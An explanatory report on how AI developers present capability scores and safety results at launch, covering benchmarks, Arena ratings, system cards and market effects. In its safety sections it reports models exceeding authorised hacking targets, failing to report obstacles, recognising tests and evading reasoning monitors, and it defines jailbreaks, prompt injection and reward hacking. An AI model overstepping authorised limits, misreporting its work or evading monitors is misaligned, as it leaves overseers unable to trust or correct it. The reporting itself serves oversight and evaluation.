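# Capability scores and safety results in the marketing of AI models

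## What do developers publish when they launch a model?

AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are general-purpose programs that write text and code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Their developers, the companies that train and release them, publish several documents with each new model. Together, these documents report the model's abilities, usually as scores on standard tests, along with results on the harm it might do and how well the developer's precautions work.

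### The documents and their readers

A launch post is the public page where a developer announces a model on the day of release. It typically starts with what the model can do, then covers coding, science and other kinds of work, with safety and availability towards the end, as in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Most posts include a table comparing the new model's test results with those of its rivals. A headline score is a result that appears in the title, the opening or the main table. Customers are the main audience, and developers often quote firms that tried the model early. For example, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes endorsements from the trading firm Jane Street and the legal software company Harvey.

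Journalists also read the launch post, and sometimes get a briefing. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed with reporters whether GPT-6 Astra marked the arrival of artificial general intelligence (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). News stories then bring the scores to more readers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) repeated OpenAI's figure for a test of professional workflows, along with the models' prices.

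A system card, or model card, is a longer document in which the developer reports tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) has sections on training data, forbidden content, flattery of users, factual errors and deception, among others. Researchers and specialist commentators read these cards most closely. Two days after the Fable 5.2 launch, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed Anthropic's card under more than a dozen headings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Regulators also have reason to read a card, because it shows how the developer applied its own safety rules to a particular model. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated such rules in 2025. Most of these rules are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

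The pricing page lists what customers pay per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. These rates are a poor guide to the total bill because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, cites a more useful figure from the system card, the average cost per task. On one coding test, Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task at its "High" setting. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, at half the price per token, averaged $12.82 at its highest setting for a nearly identical score.

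Outside organisations also publish scores, often on launch day. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index, and on November 17, 2026 it ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Fable 5.2, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Its page for each model lists the index score, speed and cost. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, for example, gives a score of 65. Customers can use these figures to compare suppliers, and investors can take the rank as a rough sign of which company is ahead. Scores are only comparable within one version of the index. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 61.2 on version 4.1.1 in September to about 57 on version 5 in November because the firm had revised the index.

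### How a benchmark produces a percentage

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The simplest kind is a multiple-choice exam, such as GPQA, which consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry with four possible answers each. Developers mostly report results on a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. A script gives the model each question, extracts the letter it chose and compares it with the answer key. The score is the percentage of correct answers. A model that answers 190 of the 198 questions correctly scores 96.0%, the figure OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Random guessing would score about 25%, so the informative part of the scale starts there.

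Software tests need a different scoring rule, since many programs can solve the same problem. SWE-bench, introduced in 2023, draws on 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives the project's code from before the repair and the original bug report or request, and must write a change to the code. The evaluator applies that change and runs two groups of automatic checks: those that failed before the human repair and passed after it, and those that passed both before and after. The task counts as solved only if every check passes, so a change that fixes the bug but breaks something else gets no credit. The score is again the share of tasks solved.

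A model's score also depends on the settings used for the test. One setting is the number of attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, in a single try and 99.2% within four. Another is the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and handles its notes. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the model must work out, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one specific to OpenAI, as Buntz reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (2026). OpenAI's launch post gave the higher number, with a footnote about the harness. A third setting is effort, meaning how much computation the model may use before it answers, and more effort does not always raise the score. On the coding test that Franzen discusses, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 a task at maximum effort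 and scored lower than it did one step down.

### How votes become ratings

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models. Some rank by benchmark score, others by people's preferences. On Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is the best known of the second type, a user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. No model meets every other model equally often, so a plain count of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, a relative of the Elo system in chess. It gives each model a rating R and assumes that the expected rate at which model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

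P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a predicted 50% chance of winning a vote. A lead of 100 points raises the higher-rated model's chance to 64%, and a lead of 200 points raises it to 76%. A computer then searches for the ratings that make the votes actually cast most probable. If model A beats model B more often than their current ratings predict, the search raises A's rating or lowers B's until the predictions fit all the votes as well as possible. Only the gaps between ratings matter, since adding 500 points to every model would leave the predictions unchanged.

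A model can therefore rank first with a very small lead. In Anthropic's launch table of November 2026, Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.2 by 1,800 to 1,785 in the head-to-head ranking of AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. If that ranking uses the usual scale, Opus 5.5 would win about 52 of 100 comparisons with Fable 5.2. Franzen notes that Fable 5.2 nevertheless met the tasks' written requirements more often. A rating from paired comparisons measures which output judges prefer, and that may not be the output that best fulfils the brief.

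### How the headline tests changed

Once the leading models all score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer separates them. This is called saturation. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects from school mathematics to law, was the standard headline test of 2023. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4 in March of that year, compared with 70.0% for its predecessor. By the middle of 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all reporting between 88% and 89% for their best models. Some questions also had wrong answers in the answer key, which left even less room for improvement. The tables in OpenAI's launch post of September 2026 omit MMLU.

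GPQA took over as the harder exam. GPT-4 scored about 39% when the test appeared in November 2023. In September 2026, all six models in OpenAI's table scored between 92.6% and 96.0%. A score of 96% on 198 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points (√(p(1 − p)/n)), so most of the differences between the six scores could be due to chance. The scores are also a poor guide to performance on other work. In the same launch post, Google's small Gemini 3.8 Flash came second of the six on GPQA Diamond, with 95.3%, but last on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, with 19.1% against GPT-6 Astra's 57.9%. Models still miss many questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a broader collection of expert questions. The best models answered fewer than one question in ten correctly when it appeared in January 2025, and the highest score in OpenAI's September 2026 table was 65.0%, by Anthropic's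 Claude Fable 5.1 using tools.

With SWE-bench, developers began comparing models on finished pieces of work instead of exam questions. The best model of October 2023 solved about 2% of its tasks. By late 2025 the leaders solved around 80% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human engineers had checked. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* still mentioned SWE-bench in June 2026, but OpenAI's September tables list other coding tests instead. One of them, FrontierCode, from the company Cognition, is stricter because a change must be good enough for the project to accept, not just pass automatic checks. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%.

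The benchmarks that developers cite at launch now change very quickly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 earlier in 2026, every leading model it tried scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI had opened a launch post by claiming that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that benchmarks have to advance along with the models. OpenAI also claimed saturation on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with a score of 98%. A near-perfect score makes a striking headline, but it leaves the next model little room to show improvement on the same test. By November OpenAI was citing Agents' Last Exam, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above the 59.3% that GPT-6 Astra had reached two months earlier.

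### Safety results and dangerous-capability evaluations

A safety result measures how often a model causes or assists harm, or how well its safeguards hold. Several measures recur in system cards:

- A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something its safeguards should block. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for somebody else, such as a web page or an email. For both, the attack success rate is the share of attempts that get through.
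- Over-refusal is the opposite fault, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have a perfect record against jailbreaks and no users.
- Reward hacking means completing a task by cheating its scoring or its rules instead of doing the work.
- The hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, is the share of questions a model could not answer correctly on which it guessed anyway. If a model gets 60 questions of 100 right, guesses wrongly on 24 and declines the other 16, its rate is 24 out of 40, or 60%. For GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort the firm measured 59% in November 2026, although only Fable 5.2 knew more of the answers.

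A good score on any of these is reassuring, within the limits of the test. Safety tests also saturate. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that its standard set of forbidden requests no longer gave a useful signal because recent models handled it almost perfectly, and announced a harder replacement.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon, so a high score means more risk. In cybersecurity, a high score is also evidence of a useful skill, because finding a weakness in software helps both defenders who want to repair it and attackers who want to use it. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% in September 2026, up from 78.5% for OpenAI's previous model. OpenAI presented the result as an achievement in the opening paragraph of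 its launch page. Further down, it reported that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold in its own risk rules and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

That launch post also reports a safety result from hacking tests. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and counted how often they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The new model was therefore better at hacking and, in this test, better behaved, and readers could not have worked out either result from the other.

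Testers usually switch safeguards off when they measure dangerous capabilities, to find out what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Britain's government-run AI Security Institute did this in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), where the task was to break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience. The result does not show what an ordinary customer could get the public version to do. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, for example, are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos goes only to vetted users. A capability test with the safeguards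 off should give roughly the same result for both, but a test of the safeguards should give different results.

A low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Some developers have taken precautions because of that kind of doubt. In August 2025, OpenAI applied its stricter safeguards to GPT-5's reasoning model even though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

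## Where do safety results appear in a launch, and how much is reported?

In the major launches of autumn 2026, companies mostly presented abilities first and safety near the end, as usual, and left most detailed safety measurements to the system card. But Anthropic also mentioned safety in its introduction, and OpenAI mentioned it in the first sentence when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September.

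### Three launch posts in page order

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Its post begins with improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, followed by examples from prerelease testing, such as designing three working electronic devices and solving two open problems in the physics of black holes. The next paragraph describes the safeguards that set Fable apart from Mythos. Speed and price come next, and then a paragraph labelled "Safety and alignment". (A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers and users intend.) A full section with the same name is sixth of the eight in the page's menu, after performance, coding, cybersecurity and science, and before data privacy and availability.

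OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published on November 17, began under the heading "A new standard for professional work". It presented Astra as a model for the hardest projects and Sol as one for everyday work, and promised better results with fewer tokens. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that Astra scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5% of the cost. OpenAI also called Astra the best model in the world for scientists, citing a new high on Terminal-Bench-Science, 9 points above GPT-6 Astra.

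"Safety and alignment" is the sixth of seven sections in that post, between cybersecurity and pricing. OpenAI reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. It also reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

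The GPT-6 Astra post of September 3 is the clearest exception to the usual order. In the introduction, before the sections on computer use, office work and coding, OpenAI described the model as "the world's most intelligent and aligned" and reported its 0% rate of going beyond its authorised target in the hacking test. The main discussion of safety was still the sixth of seven sections, just before availability.

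### Safety results in the comparison tables

Safety gets much less space in the tables that compare models. The tables at the end of the GPT-6 Astra post have 40 rows, six of them under "Alignment". Of the other 34 rows, 26 include a score for at least one model from Anthropic or Google, compared with only one of the six alignment rows.

That row comes from an internal OpenAI test of computer use, with tasks chosen because they tend to provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra had a failure rate of 2.4%, compared with 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5, 18.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran all the models in the same generic harness, without the extra protections its customers normally get. One of those protections, Auto-review, can refuse an action the model proposes. With Auto-review on, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 22.0% to 4.3%, and GPT-6 Astra's from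 2.4% to 1.8%. Protections can evidently affect the failure rate as much as the choice of model does, but OpenAI gave no figures for Claude with added protections. The row is therefore useful for comparing the models themselves, but a poor guide to the risk of using the finished products.

OpenAI also reported in the post that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Developers monitor this reasoning to catch a model planning something it should not do. OpenAI said it took the decline seriously. The post gives figures for the improvements in alignment, but none for this decline in either the tables or the text.

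Anthropic keeps a product page for each model, which stays up as a sales page after the launch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares the model with others on 14 benchmarks, and 11 of these comparisons include a rival developer's model. Anthropic included at least one test that Fable lost, the business workflow benchmark AutomationBench, on which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% to Fable's 51.4%. None of the 14 benchmarks is a safety result. The page describes the safeguards in words, warns that people could misuse the model's abilities for cyberattacks or bioweapons, and refers readers to the system card for the safety results.

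Three of the 14 benchmarks, two in cybersecurity and one in protein design, measure skills that could be dangerous if misused. In these rows, the scores in the Fable 5.2 column are from Mythos 5.2, which most customers cannot buy. The table has no row for how well Fable's safeguards stop ordinary customers from using those skills.

Safeguards also affect capability tables by lowering scores. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, an older and less capable Claude model often answers instead. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, although the two were the same model underneath. In a footnote, Anthropic attributed the loss to cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In November, the gap on a different test, Terminal-Bench-Science, was 0.7 points, with 74.6% for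 Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI noted that the Fable 5.2 results in its Agents' Last Exam comparison left out nine tasks that had used a fallback model. The tables show how much the safeguards lower performance, but not how many attacks they stop.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch date | September 3, 2026 | November 9, 2026 | November 17, 2026 |
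| Opening claim | Most intelligent and aligned model | Gains in coding, reasoning and vision | Better results with fewer tokens |
| Rivals in capability comparisons | Claude and Gemini models | GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon (product page) | Claude Fable 5.2, among others |
| Place of main safety section | Sixth of seven | Sixth of eight, counting the introduction | Sixth of seven |
| Examples of safety reporting | Six alignment rows, one with rivals' scores | Safety paragraph in the introduction; no safety result among the product page's 14 benchmarks | Alignment similar to GPT-6 Astra's; more unreported obstacles in two tests |

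Other developers have said even less at launch. Google's post for Gemini 3, in November 2025, had a short section on responsibility near the end. There, Google called the model its most secure yet and said that it flattered users less and resisted prompt injection better, but gave no figures and referred readers to the model card. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a detailed technical report that had no section of safety results. In the report, DeepSeek mentioned safety training mainly to explain why R1 did worse than an earlier model on a Chinese factual test, where it refused some of the questions. DeepSeek added a safety evaluation when the journal *Nature* published the work in September 2025.

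### What the system cards add

System cards are much longer than the safety sections of launch posts. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 had more than 200 pages, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had more than 70. About 27 of OpenAI's pages cover the difficulty of monitoring the model's reasoning, which the launch post covers in one paragraph. The card also covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, deception during coding, and outside tests by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's cards less detailed than Anthropic's. In *GPT-5.6*, his review of the card for an earlier OpenAI model, he called the card a light read and said it lacked many things that Anthropic includes.

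Some results in the Fable 5.2 card would be hard to reduce to a line in a launch table. In one exercise, 32 participants worked with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on a scientific problem about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth elements. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, 27 of them said that they could not have finished in the time without the model. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often misjudged how new an idea was. The exercise gives some reason for concern about what the model could help people do and some evidence of its limits, and a single percentage could not show both.

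Anthropic also reported how often the model seemed to realise that it was in a test. In automated audits, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the source of these figures, argues that the card is missing the most useful fact, which is how the model's behaviour changed when it suspected a test. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of this change, so a reader cannot tell how far to discount the good results elsewhere in the card.

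The GPT-6.2 card begins with a list of highlights, several of them unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through them:

- Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.
- Resistance to jailbreaks had got worse during development, and OpenAI changed which high-risk requests the models refuse.
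- Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising tests.
- In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Mowshowitz credited OpenAI with reporting the jailbreak problem plainly, but thought the company had no plan for the monitoring problem. He also argued that OpenAI should not be reassured by alignment scores similar to GPT-6 Astra's. In his view, tests become more misleading as models improve and the stakes rise, so an unchanged score means developers are losing ground.

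A card can also change after most people have read about the launch. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its card to explain how the hacking test in the launch post's introduction related to the model's training, and to an earlier incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face that had inspired the test. A model trained on situations similar to a test may pass it without behaving as well elsewhere. OpenAI also added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. This warning is an important qualification to the 0% in the launch post, but OpenAI added it only after the launch-day news stories had appeared.

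Outside testers may publish even later. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and described its tests in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch, but published its summary on December 2, fifteen days after the launch, so customers choosing a model on launch day could not have read SecureBio's account.

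### Counts of what developers report

In an early attempt to measure safety reporting across the industry, Röttger and colleagues checked which published safety datasets appeared in model releases and popular benchmark collections. HELM Safety, a safety benchmark from Stanford University, cites their finding that only 12 of 102 published safety benchmarks had been used on leading models by March 2024. Some of the other 90 may have been too narrow or too weak to be worth running. The count also excludes developers' private tests, so it probably understates how much testing they do. The count does show that few public tests gave outsiders a common basis for comparing leading models.

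Later surveys cover companies instead of datasets. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores developers on 100 items of public information about their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. In that edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed the list of companies and many of the items between editions, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test. The index also covers training data, computing power and effects on society, so a company could do well on safety reporting and still get a low total.

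In its AI Safety Index of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, looked more narrowly at testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm. Three of the seven leading developers it assessed, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing of this kind. Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI did not. This figure is more relevant to a customer comparing suppliers. The three companies that published the most about their models' dangers were also among the most advanced, so a search for alarming safety findings would turn up more about them than about competitors that had published little.

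### Late and missing reports

The most common complaint in 2025 was that developers released models before the safety report was ready, or without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and published a model card about three weeks later. The company said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. But customers could already use the model, and Google had announced its benchmark scores on the first day. The first version of the card was short, and critics said it gave too little detail to judge Google's tests for dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking a commitment to safety reporting.

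OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and would not get one. That reasoning makes sense for dangerous-capability evaluations, since a model weaker than those already on the market is unlikely to create a new danger of that kind. It is less convincing for jailbreaks, factual errors or over-refusal, because weaker models can have these problems too, and OpenAI was selling GPT-4.1 to businesses that would build products on it. When GPT-4.1 came to ChatGPT a month later, OpenAI published some of the model's safety results on a new web page for such tests.

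xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, waited longer. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with strong claims about its test scores and published a model card about six weeks later, in August. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised the release publicly in the meantime.

OpenAI has published cards more promptly in recent launches. The GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 cards came out on launch day, and the GPT-5.6 card came out before the model's general release. Mowshowitz wrote that while people waited, the card was the best hint of what the model could do. An early card therefore serves partly as a preview of the product, which gives people who cannot yet try the model a reason to read it.

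### News coverage of the November launches

Many news stories about the November launches followed the order of the launch posts. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, described the release as faster, cheaper and better than its predecessor. He explained how Fable's safeguards differ from Mythos's, and mentioned in passing that earlier versions had gone "rogue in testing" and that a government directive had forced Anthropic to withdraw them temporarily. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* took its headline from praise for the model. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* covered coding, cybersecurity, access rules and Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

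Critical coverage of GPT-6.2 was mostly about the product's quality. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that early testers had seen the models get stuck in loops, stop before finishing a task and give confusing answers, despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed late improvements. The programmer Simon Willison tried the models on launch day. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026), he compared their prices with those of earlier models, had them draw pelicans riding bicycles and quoted a tester's complaint about baffling questions in the middle of a long task, but he reported no safety results. Both writers looked beyond OpenAI's benchmark scores, but for faults that a user would notice within a few hours. A user is unlikely to discover in that time that a model evades monitoring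 or behaves differently in tests.

Some reports began with risk. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), a short article published the day after the GPT-6.2 launch, focused on the system card's ratings for self-improvement, cybersecurity and biology. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), noted that Fable 5.2 was Anthropic's first release since the evaluation group METR published a report estimating that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9. Both stories were about how powerful the models had become. They gave less attention to how well the safeguards worked, although that is the part of the risk a developer can most directly improve before a launch.

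Specialist writers covered both capabilities and safety, but often in separate articles. Mowshowitz reviewed Fable 5.2's system card, then assessed the model as a tool five days later. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, he described Anthropic's official pitch as a lower price, higher speed and clearer communication. A reader interested only in whether to buy the model could skip the article on the system card.

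News coverage gave safeguards more prominence when they explained why a product had become available at all. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) introduced Fable 5 as a safer version of a model that Anthropic had given to only a handful of organisations.

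## What is a high score or leaderboard rank worth, and how do developers get one?

Developers work hard to score well. They test many versions of a model before choosing one to release, and they pay outside firms for evaluations. They presumably expect a high score to bring in customers or investors. Direct evidence that it does is weaker than the evidence of their effort, and much of it comes from firms that sell rankings or have invested in a company that does.

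### Usage and share prices after a record score

OpenRouter is a marketplace where programmers can use models from many developers through a single account. It counts the tokens each model handles, so researchers can track usage after a launch. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that customers took up new models quickly and that usage levelled off within weeks. Some releases mainly attracted new users, while others took business from competing models. Many apps used several models at once. Customers like these can switch to a new top-ranked model with little effort, so they probably respond to rankings faster than a company that has signed a long contract with one supplier.

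Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026) tries to measure the response to the scores themselves. It covers 392 new records that models set on 46 benchmarks between February 2023 and March 2026. For each record, it compares the developer's average share of OpenRouter tokens in the eight weeks before with its average share in the four weeks after. Anthropic's share was 49% higher on average after a record. OpenAI's was 17% higher, but its median change was a 2.4% fall, so a few large jumps must account for the average. Google's 4% rise could easily have been chance, and Meta lost share after its five records.

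Part of these gains may come from an existing trend. The midpoints of the two periods are six weeks apart, so a developer whose share was already growing by 5% a week would show a rise of about a third even without a record. Developers also tend to launch a new model with new prices, new features and a marketing campaign, as Synopticon Research acknowledges. To isolate the value of the score, a researcher would need two equally good models, launched in the same way, with different published scores.

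The share-price results are harder to interpret. The analysis compares each company's return, from two days before a record to ten days after, with the return that the wider market's movement would predict. Google's shares did 2.4% better than predicted over 64 records, and Meta's did 11.3% better over only six. OpenAI has no publicly traded shares, so the analysis uses Microsoft's, which did 1.3% worse over 169 records. The average across all 243 records in the table is almost exactly zero. That fits the report's headline finding that markets do not react to records, yet every company's own result counts as statistically significant. The significance is probably overstated, because one launch can set records on several benchmarks at once, and Google's 64 records may therefore represent far fewer launches.

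In August 2025 Google tested an unreleased image model on Arena under the codename "Nano Banana", and users were delighted with it. According to Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena's $1.7B Vision*, a summary of an interview with Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, the episode changed Google's market share overnight and moved billions of dollars in stock. The model did bring many new users to Google's Gemini app. But a week after the model's release, a US judge ruled that Google could keep its Chrome browser, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, rose about 9% in a day. Angelopoulos also has an obvious interest in claiming that an Arena preview can move markets.

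The best-known market reaction to an AI launch had more to do with cost than rank. On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1, which was already on sale, and those scores made the comparison between the two credible. Investors were alarmed that a Chinese company had apparently matched o1 so cheaply, and that developers might therefore need fewer chips.

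### How buyers choose

Surveys of business customers suggest that rankings help a model get onto a shortlist. A June 2025 report by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, based on a survey of 100 chief information officers, found that buyers increasingly used public rankings such as Arena's as a first filter, then relied on their own test data and their programmers' opinions. The firm had invested in Arena, so it had a reason to emphasise the use of rankings. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) reported that businesses were no longer satisfied with standardised scores and wanted to know which model suited their own work.

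Customers also tend to stay with their current supplier. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in mid-2025. Over the previous year, 11% had switched suppliers, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. Those who switched cared more about performance than price. A new record score may therefore help more with customers starting a new project than with a rival's existing customers.

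Personal recommendations may matter more than either. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they chose models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from people they knew or trusted, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. The participants distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide, and they preferred rankings based on human votes to those based on fixed tests. Seven wanted leaderboards to include information about cost, which was the most common request. The participants were mostly doctoral students recruited through one university department and its contacts, so the results are weak evidence of how a company such as a bank buys software. Leaderboards may also influence choices indirectly, since a colleague who recommends a model may have found it on one.

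Some customers care much more about price than others. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that hobbyists and developers' automated pipelines were very sensitive to cost. Companies with critical tasks were willing to pay high prices, because a few dollars of model use was trivial compared with the cost of an hour of a programmer's time. A low price was not enough to make a weak model popular. Quality therefore often matters more than price for difficult work, but customers stay for the quality they see in use, which a published score can only suggest.

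Distribution can make up for a poor ranking. Meta put its assistant, Meta AI, into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and said in May 2025 that it had reached a billion monthly users. The month before, its new Llama 4 models had disappointed many reviewers. The assistant was in apps that people already used, and few of them had chosen it by comparing models.

### Arena's revenue and customers

Arena, called LMArena until early 2026, ranks models as a business. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. People can still compare models on the site for free. The company pays to run the models and gets users' votes in return. Angelopoulos told users in *$100M in eight months* that Arena had collected more than 82 million votes by the middle of 2026 and had over 10 million visitors a month.

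The growth has been very fast:

| Date | Annualised revenue | Investment | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | No paid product yet | $100 million | About $600 million |
| January 2026 | Over $30 million | $150 million | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | $100 million | | |
| October 2026 | Over $100 million | $200 million | $3.1 billion |

Roof and Drew reported the January valuation in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the revenue at that time. The October figures come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Annualised revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year, so $100 million means about $8.3 million a month. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Angelopoulos has acknowledged this income is not recurring. Customers pay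 for what they use, and they could use much less next year.

Arena's paying customers are AI developers and other large companies, to which it has sold a service called AI Evaluations since September 2025. It said at the launch that buyers would receive detailed analysis based on users' feedback, along with samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery times. The research firm Sacra reports that the price depends on the number of comparisons, votes and prompts, and that developers can use the service to test unreleased versions of a model. Sacra infers from the speed of the growth that most of the early revenue came from a few leading developers and large enterprises.

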